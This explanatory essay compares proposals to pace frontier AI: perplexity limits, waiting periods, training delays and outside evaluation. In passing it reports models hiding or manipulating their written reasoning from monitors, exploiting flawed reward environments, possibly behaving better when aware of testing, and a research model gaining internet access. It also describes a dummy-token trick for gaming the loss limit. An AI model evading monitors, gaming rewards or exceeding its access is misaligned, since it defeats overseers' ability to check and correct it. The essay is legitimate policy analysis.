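A limit on loss applies to the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit to not crossing them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. The industry would name a first limit and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before exceeding it, then set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki also wants shared norms for testing the resulting models, and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

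Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method of having one model read the reasoning that another writes out. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, and supervision gives a model a reason to hide things. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down. This last reason connects the limit to its purpose, because a falling loss itself contributes to weakening the monitors.

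The limit's main advantage over a compute threshold is that it would trigger whether the loss fell because of compute, data or methods, and regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces a post in which Cotra, who helped measure the steepening in OpenAI's curve, calls perplexity a natural metric to create limits around.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare across companies. A given loss doesn't correspond to any test that would tell a developer what to do. The measure ignores advances made outside pretraining, and the irreducible loss is unknown.

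The comparison problem looks fixable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose one company splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and another splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.54. Both models have a total loss of about 190 nats on the passage, or 0.19 per character, despite their different losses per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

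Supporters of an immediate limit are also not worried about the unknown floor or the missing link between loss and abilities, because these only make it hard to decide when a limit should start. That answer will satisfy people who already think development should slow. It doesn't help someone who wants to let companies continue until their models become dangerous, because nobody knows at what loss that happens.

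### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit set at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. It also would not have detected the 2024 break.

A developer near the limit has a reason to game the measure because it benefits from a worse score. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's argument that making the loss worse has almost no downside for the developer, since neither customers nor staff use the raw pretrained model. To look worse on a capability index, a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

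A developer could raise its model's loss this way with very little effort. If it moves 1% of the probability from every real token to a dummy token that never occurs, each correct token's probability is multiplied by 0.99, and the loss rises everywhere by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The ranking of the real tokens doesn't change, and the developer can easily undo the adjustment. A loss difference of 0.01 equals more than three weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.156 a year, or five and a half months at the old rate of 0.022.

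An auditor who read the code would spot that at once. Larsen and colleagues give an even cruder example, a model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They expect subtler versions, and suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and datasets and briefly retrain the model to bring out anything its developer had suppressed. Cases without cheating are harder to handle. If a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in blanks, their next-token loss may get worse for legitimate reasons, and a rule would need a provision for that.

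Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards riskier training. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks its models practise on. If the reward in one of them has a flaw, intense training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, and Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

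As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan published misalignment scores (lower is better) from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored low partly because it behaves better when it knows it is being observed. The comparison also doesn't test the trade-off. That would require comparing a small base model given heavy reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one given light reinforcement learning.

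Pachocki has the opposite worry. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and signs that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models, but answers that the models that monitor them improve too. The two chief scientists therefore disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and neither has published an experiment that would settle the question.

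Don't Worry About the Vase complained on 30 November that Anthropic rejected others' measures without naming one of its own. Kaplan's post four days later named several. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain.

Combining measures makes sense because each has missed something. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while the outside capability indices stayed on theirs, so a limit on an index alone would have given no early warning. Indices also come late because developers can measure them only after a model is trained.

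### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A limit on training doesn't stop research. Lorica relays Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, which would build up an overhang.

Suppose developers agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 for six months, and their research would otherwise have lowered it by 0.156 a year. If research continues at full speed, the next model after the limit is lifted can immediately reach a loss of 0.622, the same as it would have been without the limit. If the limit halves the pace of research, the next model reaches 0.661, and three months of the delay are permanent.

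If a company trained and released that model within a month, its loss would fall by 0.078 that month, six times the rate before the limit. An analyst who didn't know about the backlog could also mistake this jump for a new scaling regime. OpenAI's flat years and steep 2026 may be an unplanned version of the same pattern.

Larsen and colleagues consider the overhang one of the proposal's most serious problems. Someone could leak or steal the unused methods and speed up a competitor that had never agreed to the limit. A company that broke the agreement could quickly get to where it would have been without the limit. They also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning alone. Those systems could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

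They still favour the proposal, even a simple version in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and some limits might last or be lifted gradually. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and tighten the standard. The gap around reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete, but not harmful unless the proposal crowds out better rules, and they think an agreed standard is more likely to make further limits easier. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

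This argument is sound for a limit of a few months, which would create only a small backlog. It gets weaker the longer the limit lasts, because the backlog and the reward for breaking the agreement both grow. Larsen and colleagues would be much more enthusiastic about the rule if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

Their organisation prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also ranks this first. The cap slows the experiments that produce new methods from the day it starts, so nobody needs to detect a change of slope first. But it also creates an overhang, because a company could switch the idle processors back to research and progress would spike.

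Stein-Perlman raises another problem, which applies to any limit tied to a safety milestone. Nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. A limit without a credible test for when to lift it will either become permanent or end when someone loses patience.

### Delays and waiting periods

Anthropic slowed down without waiting for an agreement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the reasons as better security for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

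Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For legislation, its CEO, Dario Amodei, suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The AI Futures Project ran both measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports the median delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

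| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with their existing models, and the run that starts in January will use whatever they have learned since November.

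These estimates are very uncertain, and the same group's model had recently underestimated how much AI would speed up research. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a waiting period interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next, while starting one run later mostly doesn't. The two-to-three-day figure also doesn't measure what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day.

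A waiting period also slows research proportionally more as research cycles get shorter. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to a six-month cycle and about 18% to a 2.6-month cycle. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

The effect of a waiting rule depends on which models it covers. Amodei's proposed law covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", while Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A company that made small weekly updates to its internal model might never trigger Amodei's rule, however steep its curve became.

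Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

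OpenAI's pause in September had a different trigger. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Two weeks before the pause, Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that voluntary slowdowns should become common until the industry shares safety standards.

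A pause triggered by an incident needs no forecast or agreed metric, and the cause is usually clear. But it starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A steep rise in capability with no visible misbehaviour would not trigger it, and neither would misbehaviour that a model hid.

### What outside evaluators would need to see

All of these rules except a pause after an incident work better if someone outside the company can tell why its curve changed. A chart of loss against release date isn't enough to identify the cause. Each of the following would help rule out at least one explanation.

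| Evidence | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Training compute for every point on the loss chart | Did the loss fall faster because the runs got bigger? |
| Old and new methods, each tested at several scales | Is the gain one-off, or is the slope steeper? |
| The date each pretraining run ended, and which products share a base model | Did release schedules or repeated points bend the line? |
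| Loss per character on several kinds of text that no developer has trained on | Does the test favour recent models, and how do companies compare? |
| Reinforcement learning compute, with scores before and after that stage | How much progress does the loss miss? |
| Results from unreleased models, tested in the same way as released ones | How far behind is the public trend? |

Unreleased models matter most when the curve is steep. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model from November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That difference is almost three months of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year, but would have been more than five months at the old rate of about 15. Such comparisons don't mean much unless the test conditions match. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's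 chart, but the company tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

Evaluators would also need to see how the research is done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The compute figures would show whether the company had moved processors from safety work to capabilities research, or from experiments to one very large run. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and Amodei writes that the first have begun work.

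Access alone doesn't inform the public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This at least lets readers see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their loss curves, and McCandlish disclosed a bound on training compute despite the competitive disadvantage. Don't Worry About the Vase calls for Google and the other frontier developers to publish their losses too. It says that figures outsiders can't yet compare across companies would be acceptable, because the most useful thing to see first is how loss changes within one family of models.
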